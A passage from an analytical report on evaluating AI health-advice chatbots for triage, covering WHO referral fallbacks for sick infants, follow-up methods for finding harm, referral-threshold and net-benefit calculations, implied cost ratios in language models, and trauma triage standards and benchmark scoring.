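When most families do not follow a correct referral, offering an option they can accept may achieve more than repeating the referral more firmly. The World Health Organization (WHO) came to this view about infants under two months with signs of serious infection, for whom it had advised hospital admission and seven to ten days of injected antibiotics. In Karachi, up to three-quarters of families refused admission even when transport and treatment were free, because very poor households could not afford a long stay far from home (*Simplified antibiotic regimens for treatment of clinical severe infection*). *Costs and cost-effectiveness of management of possible serious bacterial infections* puts refusal at 60–80% in low-resource settings.

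Researchers in Africa and Asia therefore tested treatment outside hospital in infants whose caregivers had refused admission. They compared regimens with fewer injections against a fuller course, also given outside hospital. Results were equivalent, and a later pooled analysis, *Oral amoxicillin plus gentamicin regimens may be superior*, examined whether one of the simpler regimens was better. Because all the families had refused admission, these trials could not show whether treatment near home was as good as hospital care.

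WHO's *Managing Possible Serious Bacterial Infection in Young Infants* (2015) kept hospital as the preferred option and added a fallback:

| Infant's condition | Preferred advice | If the family cannot or will not go |
|---|---|---|
| Fast breathing only, age 0–6 days | Hospital | Amoxicillin by mouth for seven days |
| Fast breathing only, age 7–59 days | Amoxicillin from a trained health worker, no referral | Not applicable |
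| Clinical severe infection, such as fever or severe chest indrawing | Hospital | Gentamicin injections for two or seven days, amoxicillin by mouth and close follow-up |
| Critical illness, such as convulsions or inability to feed | Hospital, after a first dose of antibiotics | No alternative |

WHO (2024) has since issued new recommendations, which again cover care outside hospital where referral is not possible.

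In *Inpatient versus outpatient management of young infants with a single low-mortality-risk sign*, Baqui, Shahidullah and colleagues (2025) then tested whether some of these infants needed hospital at all. They randomly assigned 7,001 infants at hospitals in six countries to inpatient or outpatient treatment. Each infant had exactly one of three signs: a temperature of 38°C or more, severe chest indrawing, or fast breathing in the first week of life. Outpatients had two daily injections of gentamicin and seven days of oral amoxicillin, and inpatients had seven days of injections.

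The infant died, became critically ill, developed another sign of illness or failed to recover in 269 outpatient cases (7.7%) and 272 inpatient cases (7.8%). Nine outpatients and 23 inpatients died. One explanation the researchers offer is that infants catch infections in hospital, though the comparison of deaths is based on only 32 cases. They want WHO to make outpatient treatment the first choice for these infants, even where a hospital is within reach.

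The trial changes what counts as over-triage. Sending a feverish newborn to hospital takes the family's money and time and, if the difference in deaths is real, puts the baby at slightly greater risk than treatment at a clinic. But the baby still needs treatment. Every outpatient received antibiotics the same day, another injection the next day and several follow-up visits. The researchers also excluded low-birthweight babies and those with any other danger sign.

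A coach could use the same structure as WHO's fallback. It would advise the pregnant woman with the headache to go to hospital now and offer no alternative, because her condition could become critical within hours. For an illness that a nearby clinic can treat, it could name hospital first and the clinic second. An evaluator can then score the fallback separately on whether it is safe and whether it exists where the user lives.

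### Measuring harm after release

After a chatbot is released, its users have real outcomes, but those outcomes are hard to find. Released chatbots also answer in conversation, and Linzmayer and colleagues found that all twelve models they tested under-triaged more often in conversation than when picking a level from a list. For GPT-5.4, the under-triage rate rose from 8.5% with the list to 17.8% in conversation.

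User complaints are a poor way to find harm, partly because patients who die cannot complain. The man with double vision described ChatGPT's reply as "valuable, precise and understandable", and a company relying on ratings would have counted his conversation as a success. In KFF's poll, 92% of people who had used AI for physical health advice were at least somewhat satisfied with its quality. West Health reports that 11% of recent users had received AI advice they believed was unsafe, but this excludes anyone who did not recognise the danger.

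Follow-up calls catch more, and could be modelled on the study by Jarolimova and colleagues, in which staff logged each referral as it happened, searched the health centre's registers for the child, and visited the family two to three weeks later. A coach's developer could draw a random sample of conversations that mention a symptom, including those where the coach ignored it. Callers would ask after two days, and again after a few weeks, what the person did, when they reached care, what it cost and what they would have done without the coach. Callers also need a plan for people who are still ill. The Ugandan interviewers sent any child who had not improved straight to the health centre.

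People who cannot be reached may be the ones who came to harm. Suppose the developer calls 1,000 users whom the coach told to stay home, and 910 answer. Five of those 910 had ended up in hospital, a rate of 5.5 per 1,000. If five of the 90 who did not answer were also in hospital, the rate among all 1,000 is 10 per 1,000. Callers should try relatives, or visit, before giving up. Even if the developer reaches every user and finds no serious harm, a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7 per 1,000.

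Linking conversations to hospital records can cover more users, but it requires their consent, and 77% of adults in KFF's poll were concerned about the privacy of medical information they give to AI tools. People who consent may differ from those who refuse. Records from one hospital system also miss visits elsewhere, as Lal and colleagues missed visits to private clinics. They probably miss more visits by uninsured people, who may use whichever clinic will see them.

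Rare, severe harms are easier to find by starting at the hospital. Staff can ask each patient who arrives late with a stroke or severe infection when the symptoms began and whether they consulted a chatbot, then ask permission to read the conversation. Reviewers can judge whether the delay ruled out a treatment, as the Japanese researchers did. These cases can't give a rate of harm, because they leave out everyone the chatbot advised well. The hospital can also ask the same questions of patients with the same illness who arrived in time. If a much larger share of the late arrivals had received reassuring advice, the advice probably contributed to their delay.

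Hospital reviews still miss people who die elsewhere. In the study by Hetzel and colleagues, 24% of the deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 45% in Nigeria and 58% in Uganda happened at home or on the way to a facility. Staff learned of these deaths by visiting each child's home after 28 days, postponing the interview if the family was in mourning. In remote areas, a developer would need to arrange similar follow-up with community health workers, who hear about deaths that hospitals don't record.

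None of these methods shows what would have happened without the coach. A developer can get part of the answer by randomly assigning users to two versions, for example one that only advises care and one that also sends a message the next day asking whether the person went. The developer can then compare how many people with urgent symptoms reach care, and how soon. The callers should not know which version each person used, and the developer should keep both versions fixed until the comparison ends, because an update to the underlying model could change the advice.

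## From the costs of the two errors to a referral threshold

Suppose a coach estimates that a user has a 3% chance of an emergency. Whether it should send her to hospital depends on how much of a burden the trip would be, how much harm the emergency would do untreated, and how much of that harm the hospital could prevent. These factors determine a referral threshold, the probability of needing care above which referring someone is the better choice.

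### Deriving the threshold

Call the cost of the trip c, the harm of an untreated emergency H, and the share of that harm which care at the destination averts e. Any unit will do for c and H as long as it is the same for both. If the user follows the advice, the harm she suffers is one of four amounts:

| Advice | She has an emergency | She does not |
|---|---|---|
| Go to hospital | c + (1 − e)H | c |
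| Stay home | H | 0 |

Let p be the probability that she has an emergency. Staying home does an expected harm of pH. Going to hospital costs c whether or not she is ill, and leaves an expected harm of p(1 − e)H that treatment cannot prevent. Going is better when

c + p(1 − e)H < pH

Subtracting p(1 − e)H from both sides leaves c < peH, so the coach should refer her when

p > c / (eH)

Textbooks usually write the threshold as the cost of an unnecessary referral divided by the sum of the costs of both errors, which gives the same number. An unnecessary referral costs c, because staying home would have cost nothing. A missed emergency costs H, but a referral would still have cost c + (1 − e)H, so the error itself costs only the difference, eH − c. The two error costs add up to eH, so the threshold is c/(eH), as above.

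Under the textbook formula, if one missed emergency is as bad as five unnecessary referrals, the referral threshold is 1/(1 + 5), or one in six. If it is as bad as ten, the threshold is one in eleven.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applied this reasoning to doctors deciding whether to treat a patient. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies it to clinics in rural Burkina Faso and notes that a threshold can also be used to decide when to refer patients to a higher level of care.

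Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) work through an example about surgery for suspected ovarian cancer in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, and estimate 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that doctors find and treat, and 5 for an unnecessary operation. The added harm of missing a cancer is therefore 95 − 15 = 80, and the risk threshold for surgery is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

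### How the threshold moves

| Cost of trip (c) | Harm if untreated (H) | Share averted (e) | Threshold | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 99:1 |
| 5 | 100 | 1 | 5% | 19:1 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.5 | 10% | 9:1 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.5 | 5% | 19:1 |

A user with a 3% chance of an emergency should go to the hospital if the trip costs 1 and stay home if it costs 5. At a cost of 5, the threshold is 5%, but it doubles to 10% if the hospital can prevent only half the harm. If the emergency would also do twice as much harm, the threshold returns to 5%.

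An evaluator who overlooks e and reads the third row as "an untreated emergency is 20 times as bad as a trip" would set the threshold at one in 21, or 4.8%, less than half the correct figure. The evaluator would be blaming the coach for harm that the hospital could not have prevented. If care averts only 5% of the harm, a trip costing 5 isn't worth making even for someone who certainly has an emergency.

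The threshold for taking a drug also depends on how well it works. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a drug that gives 1% of patients a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, only patients with a heart attack risk of at least 10% should take it. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends the classic model to include the chance that treatment fails, and finds that thresholds can rise substantially.

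So far we have assumed that users always follow the advice. If only some do, and people with emergencies are no more likely to go than others, the threshold stays the same, because the expected cost and benefit of a referral shrink in the same proportion. If sicker people are more likely to go, the threshold falls. In one area of Uganda, Lal and colleagues found that 15% of children with severe signs completed their referrals, compared with 7% of other children. At those rates, a 10% threshold would drop to about 5%, because families would ignore a larger share of the unnecessary referrals than of the necessary ones.

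A coach can also ask a question before it decides. Pauker and Kassirer derived one threshold for when a test becomes worthwhile and another for when to treat without it. For a coach, a question is a nearly free test. Imagine 1,000 women late in pregnancy who each mention only a headache, 30 of whom have pre-eclampsia. Suppose that 100 of the women would say, if asked, that they also see spots, and that 21 of those 100 have the disease. With c at 5, H at 100 and e at 1, the total harm is:

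| What the coach does | Women sent to hospital | Cases missed | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends nobody | 0 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Sends everyone | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Asks about spots and sends those who see them | 100 | 9 | 1,400 |

A coach that applied the 5% threshold straight away would tell all 1,000 women to stay home, since each has a 3% risk. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would have applied the threshold too early.

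A coach that sends people to different places needs more than one threshold. A walk-in clinic down the road has a lower c than a hospital two hours away, and probably a lower e for a woman with pre-eclampsia. The threshold between self-care and seeing a clinician therefore needs its own values of c and e.

### A threshold already in use

The guideline for suspected cancer in England and Wales uses an explicit risk threshold. In 2015, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence lowered the threshold for urgently referring most adults from 5% to 3%. The change implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as bad as an unnecessary referral, up from 19 times. According to Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025), in *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, the 3% threshold came from clinical consensus, which balanced earlier diagnosis against an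 overburdened health service and needless anxiety.

Nicholson and colleagues object to using one referral threshold for every cancer. A chest X-ray is cheap and does little harm, so its threshold could be lower than that for an endoscopy. They also show that a group's average risk can be a poor guide to the risk of its members. Among women whose blood level of the protein CA125 is at or above the usual cut-off, 9% have ovarian cancer, but a woman exactly at the cut-off has a risk of about 1%.

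Danger signs can mislead in the same way. If 6% of users who mention chest pain have an emergency, a coach with a 5% threshold could refer all of them, including a 20-year-old who pulled a muscle yesterday. Asking a few questions and estimating each person's risk would spare many of them the trip.

### Comparing systems by net benefit

Evaluators often have to compare a system that misses more emergencies with one that sends more people to hospital for nothing. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a measure for this called net benefit. It counts the emergencies a system refers and subtracts the unnecessary referrals, after scaling them down by the cost ratio:

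net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of users, t is the threshold, and t/(1 − t) is one divided by the cost ratio. Vickers and colleagues compare t/(1 − t) to an exchange rate. An importer who buys wine in euros and sells it in dollars has to convert one currency to calculate the profit. Similarly, the evaluator has to convert unnecessary referrals into an equivalent number of missed emergencies.

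We can try this with figures from *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyses the January test of ChatGPT Health. In that test, ChatGPT Health sent 48% of emergencies and about 10% of non-emergencies to an emergency department. The other models in the comparison caught 94–100% of emergencies, with false-alarm rates of 12–28%. Coach A has ChatGPT Health's figures. Coach B is imaginary and has the worst figure from each of the other models' ranges, a sensitivity of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, though no real model need have had both.

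Suppose each coach sees 1,000 users, 50 of whom have an emergency. Coach A refers 24 of the 50, along with 95 people who don't need it. Coach B refers 47, along with 266 who don't need it. Coach B refers 23 more emergencies but also makes 171 more unnecessary referrals. It is better only if missing one emergency is worse than making 171/23, or about 7.4, unnecessary referrals.

This is their net benefit per 1,000 users, alongside the simple policies of referring nobody and everybody:

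| Cost ratio | Threshold | Nobody | Coach A | Coach B | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 16.7% | 0 | 5.0 | −6.2 | −140.0 |
| 10:1 | 9.1% | 0 | 14.5 | 20.4 | −45.0 |
| 20:1 | 4.8% | 0 | 19.3 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| 50:1 | 2.0% | 0 | 22.1 | 41.7 | 31.0 |

At 10:1, Coach B does as much good as a system that found 20.4 emergencies and sent nobody to hospital unnecessarily. At 5:1 its net benefit is negative, so its users would be better off if it never sent anyone. Above 228:1, even Coach B refers too few people, and sending everybody would be better.

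The break-even ratio also depends on how common emergencies are:

| Share of users with an emergency | Coach B is better if a missed emergency outweighs |
|---|---|
| 11% (as in the test cases) | 3 unnecessary referrals |
| 5% | 7.4 |
| 1% | 39 |
| 0.5% | 78 |

On the test cases, almost anyone would prefer Coach B. But if only one user in 200 has an emergency, as Donner-Banzhoff and colleagues assume for symptom checkers, someone who considers a missed emergency 50 times as bad as an unnecessary referral should prefer Coach A. Neither coach is good enough for that population, because Coach A misses 26 of every 50 emergencies and Coach B sends 279 of every 1,000 people to hospital unnecessarily.

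The same calculation applies to the danger signs for newborns. In the clinic example, the 12-sign list caught two more severely ill babies than the seven-sign list but led to nine more unnecessary trips, so it is better if missing a severely ill baby is more than 4.5 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. Most people would surely say it is, so the remaining argument for the shorter list is its simplicity.

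Vickers and colleagues warn against choosing the threshold by looking for where a system does best. Evaluators should first agree on a range of reasonable ratios, then check whether the system beats the alternatives across that whole range. Wynants and colleagues suggest setting the range by asking people for the maximum number of unnecessary interventions they would accept to find one true case. They add that the threshold for a severe illness should rarely exceed 50%, since few people think a false alarm is worse than a missed case.

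### Recovering the cost ratio behind a model's advice

Any system that gives triage advice trades one error against the other, even if nobody chose a cost ratio for it, and its decisions can reveal that ratio. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer, but not below it. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

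Yamin and colleagues applied this idea to language models, in four steps:

1. They gave a model a vignette and asked only for the probability that the patient needed emergency care now.
2. In a separate conversation, they gave it the same vignette and asked for a yes-or-no decision on going to the emergency room.
3. After doing this for 1,248 versions of the vignettes, they fitted a logistic curve to find the probability at which the model switched from "no" to "yes".
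4. They converted that probability into a cost ratio. A switch at one in eleven, for example, means 10:1.

They tested six models at three levels of reasoning each, making 18 configurations. The recovered ratios described the models' behaviour fairly well. Generally, 80–100% of a model's decisions matched the rule of referring everyone above its threshold.

The models ranked patients by risk well, with an AUC of at least 0.95 for every configuration on the 576 cases in the main analysis. Their default cost ratios varied widely, from a moderate to a strong preference for avoiding missed emergencies, and changed with the reasoning setting. A developer who switches models or turns down the reasoning to save money may therefore unintentionally change how many people the coach sends to hospital.

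Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage came from how it weighed the two errors rather than from poor medical knowledge. Their evidence supports the general point that a model can rank patients well and still refer too few of them, but it is weaker as an explanation of the product's failures. The emergencies in the main analysis describe only two patients, so a high AUC shows only that the models rated those two as riskier than the others. The AUC fell to between 0.86 and 0.94 on a larger set, whose emergencies also included cases where physicians were torn between the emergency department and a doctor within 24–48 hours.

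A poorly chosen threshold also doesn't explain the whole gap. Yamin and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities implied it could at the same false-alarm rate. No single cost ratio would produce that result, and the paper suggests that ChatGPT Health may not have made a consistent trade-off between missed emergencies and false alarms.

They also could not test the product itself, because the January version is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards. They used GPT-5-mini as a stand-in, partly because its decisions matched the published ones more closely than any other model's did. But they asked it a yes-or-no question about the emergency room, whereas the original test offered four levels of care, so the two sets of decisions are not strictly comparable.

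Asking a model for its cost ratio is no substitute for measuring it. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models to state the costs they would use in four diagnosis tasks, including fever and crying in infants. All the models tested did poorly at describing the costs that best explained their own decisions.

### When the probabilities are wrong

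An implied cost ratio is only as meaningful as the model's probabilities. Suppose a model refers everyone whose estimated risk of an emergency is above 20%, which implies a ratio of 4:1. If only 5% of patients with a 20% estimate have an emergency, the model is in practice sending people to hospital at a 5% risk, which is a ratio of 19:1. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models were poorly calibrated, meaning that the models' stated probabilities did not match how often patients needed emergency care.

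A high AUC does not prevent this, because AUC depends only on how patients are ranked by risk. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted cancer risk by ten. The AUC stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it is 4% and decline a biopsy he needs.

A model may also base its decision on information that its stated probability doesn't reflect. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting each patient's true diagnosis from the model's stated probability, then checking whether adding the model's decision improved the prediction. It did, so the stated probabilities left out some of the information behind the decisions, though the gap was small for the strongest models.

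To work around poor calibration, clinicians can review a sample of local cases and agree on a cost ratio, and the developer can then choose the cut-off on the model's own scale that gives the lowest total cost on those cases. If a model estimate of 30% corresponds to a real risk of 9%, a clinic that wants a ratio of 10:1 sets the cut-off at 30%. Yamin and colleagues recommend this approach but note that it works only while the relationship between the model's estimates and the real risk stays stable.

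The reviewed sample must also have about the same share of emergencies as real use, or the evaluator must correct for the difference. Among the 576 test cases, one in nine was an emergency. Suppose half of the test patients with a certain set of symptoms had an emergency. If only 1% of real users have emergencies, the same symptoms would indicate a risk of about 7.5%. At a ratio of 10:1, the coach should refer the test patients but not the real users, even though both report the same symptoms.

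### Whether stating a cost ratio changes the advice

If a model's default ratio is wrong for its users, the obvious fix is to put the right one in its instructions. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. They gave the model the cost of each error, told it to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost, and inferred the ratio from its new decisions.

The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely when they could reason before answering, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. Without reasoning, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted to the ratios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted in the right direction at every reasoning level, but by less than the instructions called for, especially at the extremes.

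For GPT-5-mini with reasoning, stating a ratio of 5:1 or 10:1 raised the share of emergencies referred by roughly 50% without increasing unnecessary referrals. If that is a proportional rise from 48%, the model would still miss more than a quarter of emergencies. On the larger set of cases, the rise was roughly 30%, with slightly more unnecessary referrals.

Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, got much worse results from four older, freely downloadable models, Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 32 billion). Each model read the records of 768 women and classified each woman's diabetes risk as high or low in a single word. The researchers stated the cost ratio in three equivalent ways.

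A model that understands the ratio should lean further towards "high" as missed cases become costlier, and further towards "low" as false alarms do. Liu and colleagues checked this by comparing a ratio of 2:1 with 20:1, and 1:2 with 1:20. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording moved the right way on both. These were the two larger models with the original wording, and both failed when the wording changed:

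| Model and wording | Patients moved the right way when missed cases cost more | Patients moved the right way when false alarms cost more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "times as costly" | 62.4% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, "-fold more serious" | 19.8% | 97.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, original | 94.4% | 85.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, "times as costly" | 74.1% | 22.1% |
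| Qwen 2.5 32B, "-fold more serious" | 0.3% | 37.4% |

In the last row, raising the stated seriousness of a missed diagnosis from twofold to twentyfold made the model lean towards "low" for all but two of the 768 women. Someone who added that statement to make a coach safer would have made it more likely to reassure people falsely. The smaller models mostly reacted to the size of the number, whichever error it described. Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards "high" when either error was described as more serious.

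The count of 2 in 12 depends partly on which ratios the researchers compared. With 10:1 instead of 20:1, the larger Llama model shifted in the right direction in all three wordings, which would make the count 4 in 12. The test also measures how strongly the model leans toward an answer, and a small shift may not change the answer it gives.

As in the triage study, the models' internal activity contained useful information about risk. Liu and colleagues could use it to predict which women had diabetes with an AUC of up to 0.83, about as well as conventional statistical methods. When no costs were stated, all four models leaned heavily towards answering "high". Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 98% of the women with diabetes and 72% of those without it.

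The two studies used different models, prompts and tasks. Yamin and colleagues used newer models, most of which could reason before answering, and spelled out the calculation they wanted. Liu and colleagues described the costs in a single sentence, allowed a one-word answer, and studied diabetes risk from clinic measurements rather than triage. The studies were most alike in their tests of small models that did not reason, and there both found that stated costs had little reliable effect.

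A later experiment supports the view that size and reasoning explain much of the difference. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on decisions in 20 fields, including medicine. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Working step by step cut that share to 5–8% for three of the six. Training on worked decisions helped further, though the models did worse when the costs came in an unfamiliar form.

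Mentioning costs also shifted the models' probability estimates in direct answers by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence about the case was the same. With a threshold of 9%, a shift that large could easily reverse the advice. The models were also poor at detecting when a cost was missing, and answered anyway.

These results matter most for coaches that run offline on small models, as they may have to in a rural clinic without a reliable connection. Their developers should not rely on a sentence in the instructions about the costs of the two errors. It is safer to ask the model only for the probability, in a conversation that never mentions those costs, and have ordinary software compare the answer with a cut-off chosen from reviewed cases.

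If a coach relies on a stated ratio, an evaluator can copy the test by Liu and colleagues. The evaluator raises the cost of each error in turn, in several wordings, and checks that referrals rise when missed emergencies cost more and fall when unnecessary trips cost more. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the underlying model or its reasoning setting changes.

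## Choosing the weights for a particular population

Even a coach that follows a cost ratio faithfully needs someone to choose the ratio. Yamin and colleagues argue that no single ratio is right everywhere, because a crowded city emergency department, a remote clinic, a public payer and a parent awake at midnight may reasonably want different ones. To choose one, an evaluator can set a fixed limit on each type of error, work out what each policy costs and achieves, have experts write a table of costs, or ask the people the advice will affect.

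### Fixed limits and the 5% standard

The 5% limit that Verily set for missed urgent cases comes from American trauma care. Ambulance crews decide whether to take an injured person to a trauma centre, which has specialist surgical teams, or to an ordinary hospital. The American College of Surgeons has published a scheme for this decision since 1986 (Sasser, Hunt and colleagues, *Guidelines for Field Triage of Injured Patients*). *Triage of the Trauma Patient*, from EAST, an American association of trauma surgeons, gives the scheme's allowances as 5–10% under-triage and 30–50% over-triage. By 2022, the targets were at most 5% under-triage and 35% over-triage (Newgard, Fischer and colleagues, *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients*).

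The trauma surgeons' 5% figure then spread to other kinds of care. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* notes that no standard acceptable error rate exists for all patients, then cites the 5%. Patwardhan relied on remote-care reviews that use it as a proxy.

Missing 5% of emergencies is more dangerous for a chatbot than for an ambulance service, because a patient whom an ambulance crew under-triages still arrives at a hospital. Newgard and colleagues cite a study in which seriously injured adults had 25% lower one-year mortality at top-level trauma centres, so under-triage by ambulance crews matters, but doctors at the ordinary hospital treat the patient and can arrange a transfer. If a chatbot reassures a pregnant woman with pre-eclampsia, she gets no care.

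Unnecessary referrals also cost more. The injured person is already in an ambulance and will go to some hospital either way, whereas the coach's user is at home and has to find the money to travel there.

Emergencies are also rarer among a coach's users. *Cost-Effectiveness of Field Trauma Triage among Injured Adults* gives the trauma targets as a sensitivity of at least 95% and a specificity of at least 65%. In *Prospective Validation of the National Field Triage Guidelines*, 3.1% of ambulance patients were seriously injured. At that rate, a rule that just met both targets would send about 12 people without serious injuries to a trauma centre for each seriously injured patient it found. If 0.5% of a coach's users have an emergency, a coach that just met the same targets would send about 73 people to hospital unnecessarily for each emergency it found.

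A 5% limit on under-triage can mean different things, because the rate can be calculated with different denominators. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* examined which injured patients in Sweden were met by a full trauma team at the hospital. Under the older criteria, 50 severely injured patients were not met by one. They were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients who arrived without a full team, but 53.8% of the 93 severely injured patients. Only the first figure would meet the American target. By that calculation, a coach that told all its users to stay home would have an under-triage rate of 0.5% if 0.5% of them had emergencies. An evaluator who adopts a limit has to state that it applies to the share of emergencies missed.

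By that measure, trauma services do not meet the target. Newgard and colleagues cite a review that found 14–34% under-triage. *Efficacy of the Protocol for Trauma Team Activation in Taipei* reports that the Dutch limit is 10%, and that no inclusive trauma system meets either limit with acceptable over-triage. The average also hides differences between age groups. In the prospective validation, the American guidelines identified 87.4% of seriously injured children but only 51.8% of seriously injured older adults.

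Fixed limits still have advantages. A developer can publish them before the test, anyone can check the result, and a coach cannot make up for missed emergencies by sparing thousands of people an unnecessary trip. But a coach gets no credit for doing better than a limit, and the limits don't show how to trade one error against the other. Verily's assistant missed too many urgent cases but stayed far below its over-triage limit. Setting it to refer more readily might have brought both errors within their limits, but a pass-or-fail result for each error does not show this.

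### Estimating costs and outcomes

Health economists compare policies by their cost and the health they produce. In *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) modelled nine rules that English ambulance crews might use. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health or a longer period in worse health. English decision makers usually pay between £20,000 and £30,000 for an additional QALY.

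The table shows the six rules left after the researchers removed those that were poor value at any price. Each cost per QALY is relative to the rule above it.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Severely injured patients reaching a trauma centre, per 100,000 injured | Other patients sent there | Cost per additional QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4% | 88.6% | 4,607 | 13,841 | – |
| 57.0% | 80.0% | 6,331 | 21,339 | £25,039 |
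| 64.2% | 76.1% | 6,763 | 24,741 | £27,311 |
| 87.5% | 62.8% | 8,165 | 36,334 | £27,624 |
| 90.4% | 58.4% | 8,339 | 40,177 | £35,791 |
| 99.8% | 2.5% | 8,904 | 88,906 | £77,477 |

A payer willing to spend up to £20,000 should choose the rule that recognises 28.4% of severely injured patients, and one willing to spend up to £30,000 should choose the rule that recognises 87.5%. Under the first rule, more than 28.4% reach a trauma centre because ordinary hospitals transfer some of the patients it misses. Switching to the second rule brings 3,558 more severely injured patients to a trauma centre, along with 22,493 more patients without severe injuries, or about six for each additional severely injured patient. Someone still has to decide whether this trade-off is worthwhile, because the model only calculates its size.

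The results also depend on how much trauma centres help patients with moderate injuries, which is not well known. If these patients get even a quarter of the benefit that severely injured patients get, a payer with a £30,000 threshold should choose the 99.8% rule, which sends almost everyone to a trauma centre. The best rule also depended on the extra payments that English trauma centres receive for each patient, so part of the cost of an unnecessary referral was a tariff that the government could change.

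Pollard and colleagues report that in the only earlier model, from the United States, high sensitivity was also unlikely to be cost-effective. This seriously challenges the 5% target. Newgard, Staudenmayer and colleagues found that care cost an average of $5,590 more per patient in a top-level trauma centre than in an ordinary hospital, which helps explain the result. Even the organisations behind the target have accepted more misses to save trips. Sasser and colleagues cite a study of 11,892 patients in which the 2006 revision of the American scheme would have sent 1,423 fewer people to trauma centres and under-triaged 78, or about 17 or 18 trips avoided for each additional miss.

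This method has two weaknesses for a health coach. First, it needs an estimate of how much worse people do after the wrong advice. Pollard and colleagues took theirs from large North American studies, which found that severely injured patients were 1.25 times as likely to die within 30 days at an ordinary hospital. Nobody has a similar figure for people whom a chatbot told to stay home. Second, the English model counted only costs to the health and social care services. In rural Uganda, families bore about 70% of the cost of a completed referral, so the same method would miss most of the cost there.

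### A cost matrix set by experts

Experts can also assign a weight to each possible error. To do this for Nigerian primary care, Gabriel and colleagues created 200 synthetic patients with fever, based on summary statistics from 1,200 real visits to 19 health centres. For each patient, a model chooses "refer now" (within an hour), "refer today" or "treat here".

The first version, which Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) describe in *IyàwóBench*, had no cost matrix. Its safety score was the share of emergencies that a model did not label "treat here", and all six models scored 100%. Two of them almost never gave an answer the scoring program could read and were right on 1.0% and 0.5% of cases, but they still scored 100% because an unreadable answer is not "treat here".

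*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) found another problem that the score had hidden. It tested three models on the same 200 cases, and again none labelled an emergency "treat here". But Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that a clinic could run offline, answered "refer today" for 77 of the 100 emergencies. Once "refer today" stopped counting as safe for an emergency, that model's score fell from 100% to 23%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B stayed at 100%. The paper describes the 77 as patients told to come back within 24 hours, which overstates the delay, since "refer today" means a referral the same day. Still, even a few hours can matter for meningitis.

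They then assigned costs to the errors. This is their "balanced" matrix:

| Patient needs | Model answers "treat here" | "Refer today" | "Refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

A second matrix penalized missed emergencies more heavily, for places with plenty of hospital capacity. A third penalized unnecessary referrals more heavily, for places where hospitals are nearly full. The best performer was different under each matrix. Always answering "refer now" had the lowest average penalty per patient under the emergency-focused matrix, at 0.70 against 0.91 for Claude. Llama 3.1 8B did best under the matrix for nearly full hospitals, at 1.31. Llama 3.3 70B did best under the balanced matrix, at 1.86 against 1.91 for Claude.

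The balanced totals do not follow from the printed matrix. The published percentages are enough to reconstruct how many errors of each type the models made:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Always "refer now" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies labelled "refer today" | 0 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| Refer-today patients labelled "refer now" | 51 | 34 | 0 | 60 |
| Refer-today patients labelled "treat here" | 4 | 21 | 29 | 0 |
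| Treat-here patients referred | 19 | 9 | 2 | 40 |
| Average cost, recomputed | 0.71–0.90 | 0.91–1.00 | 3.82–3.84 | 1.20 |

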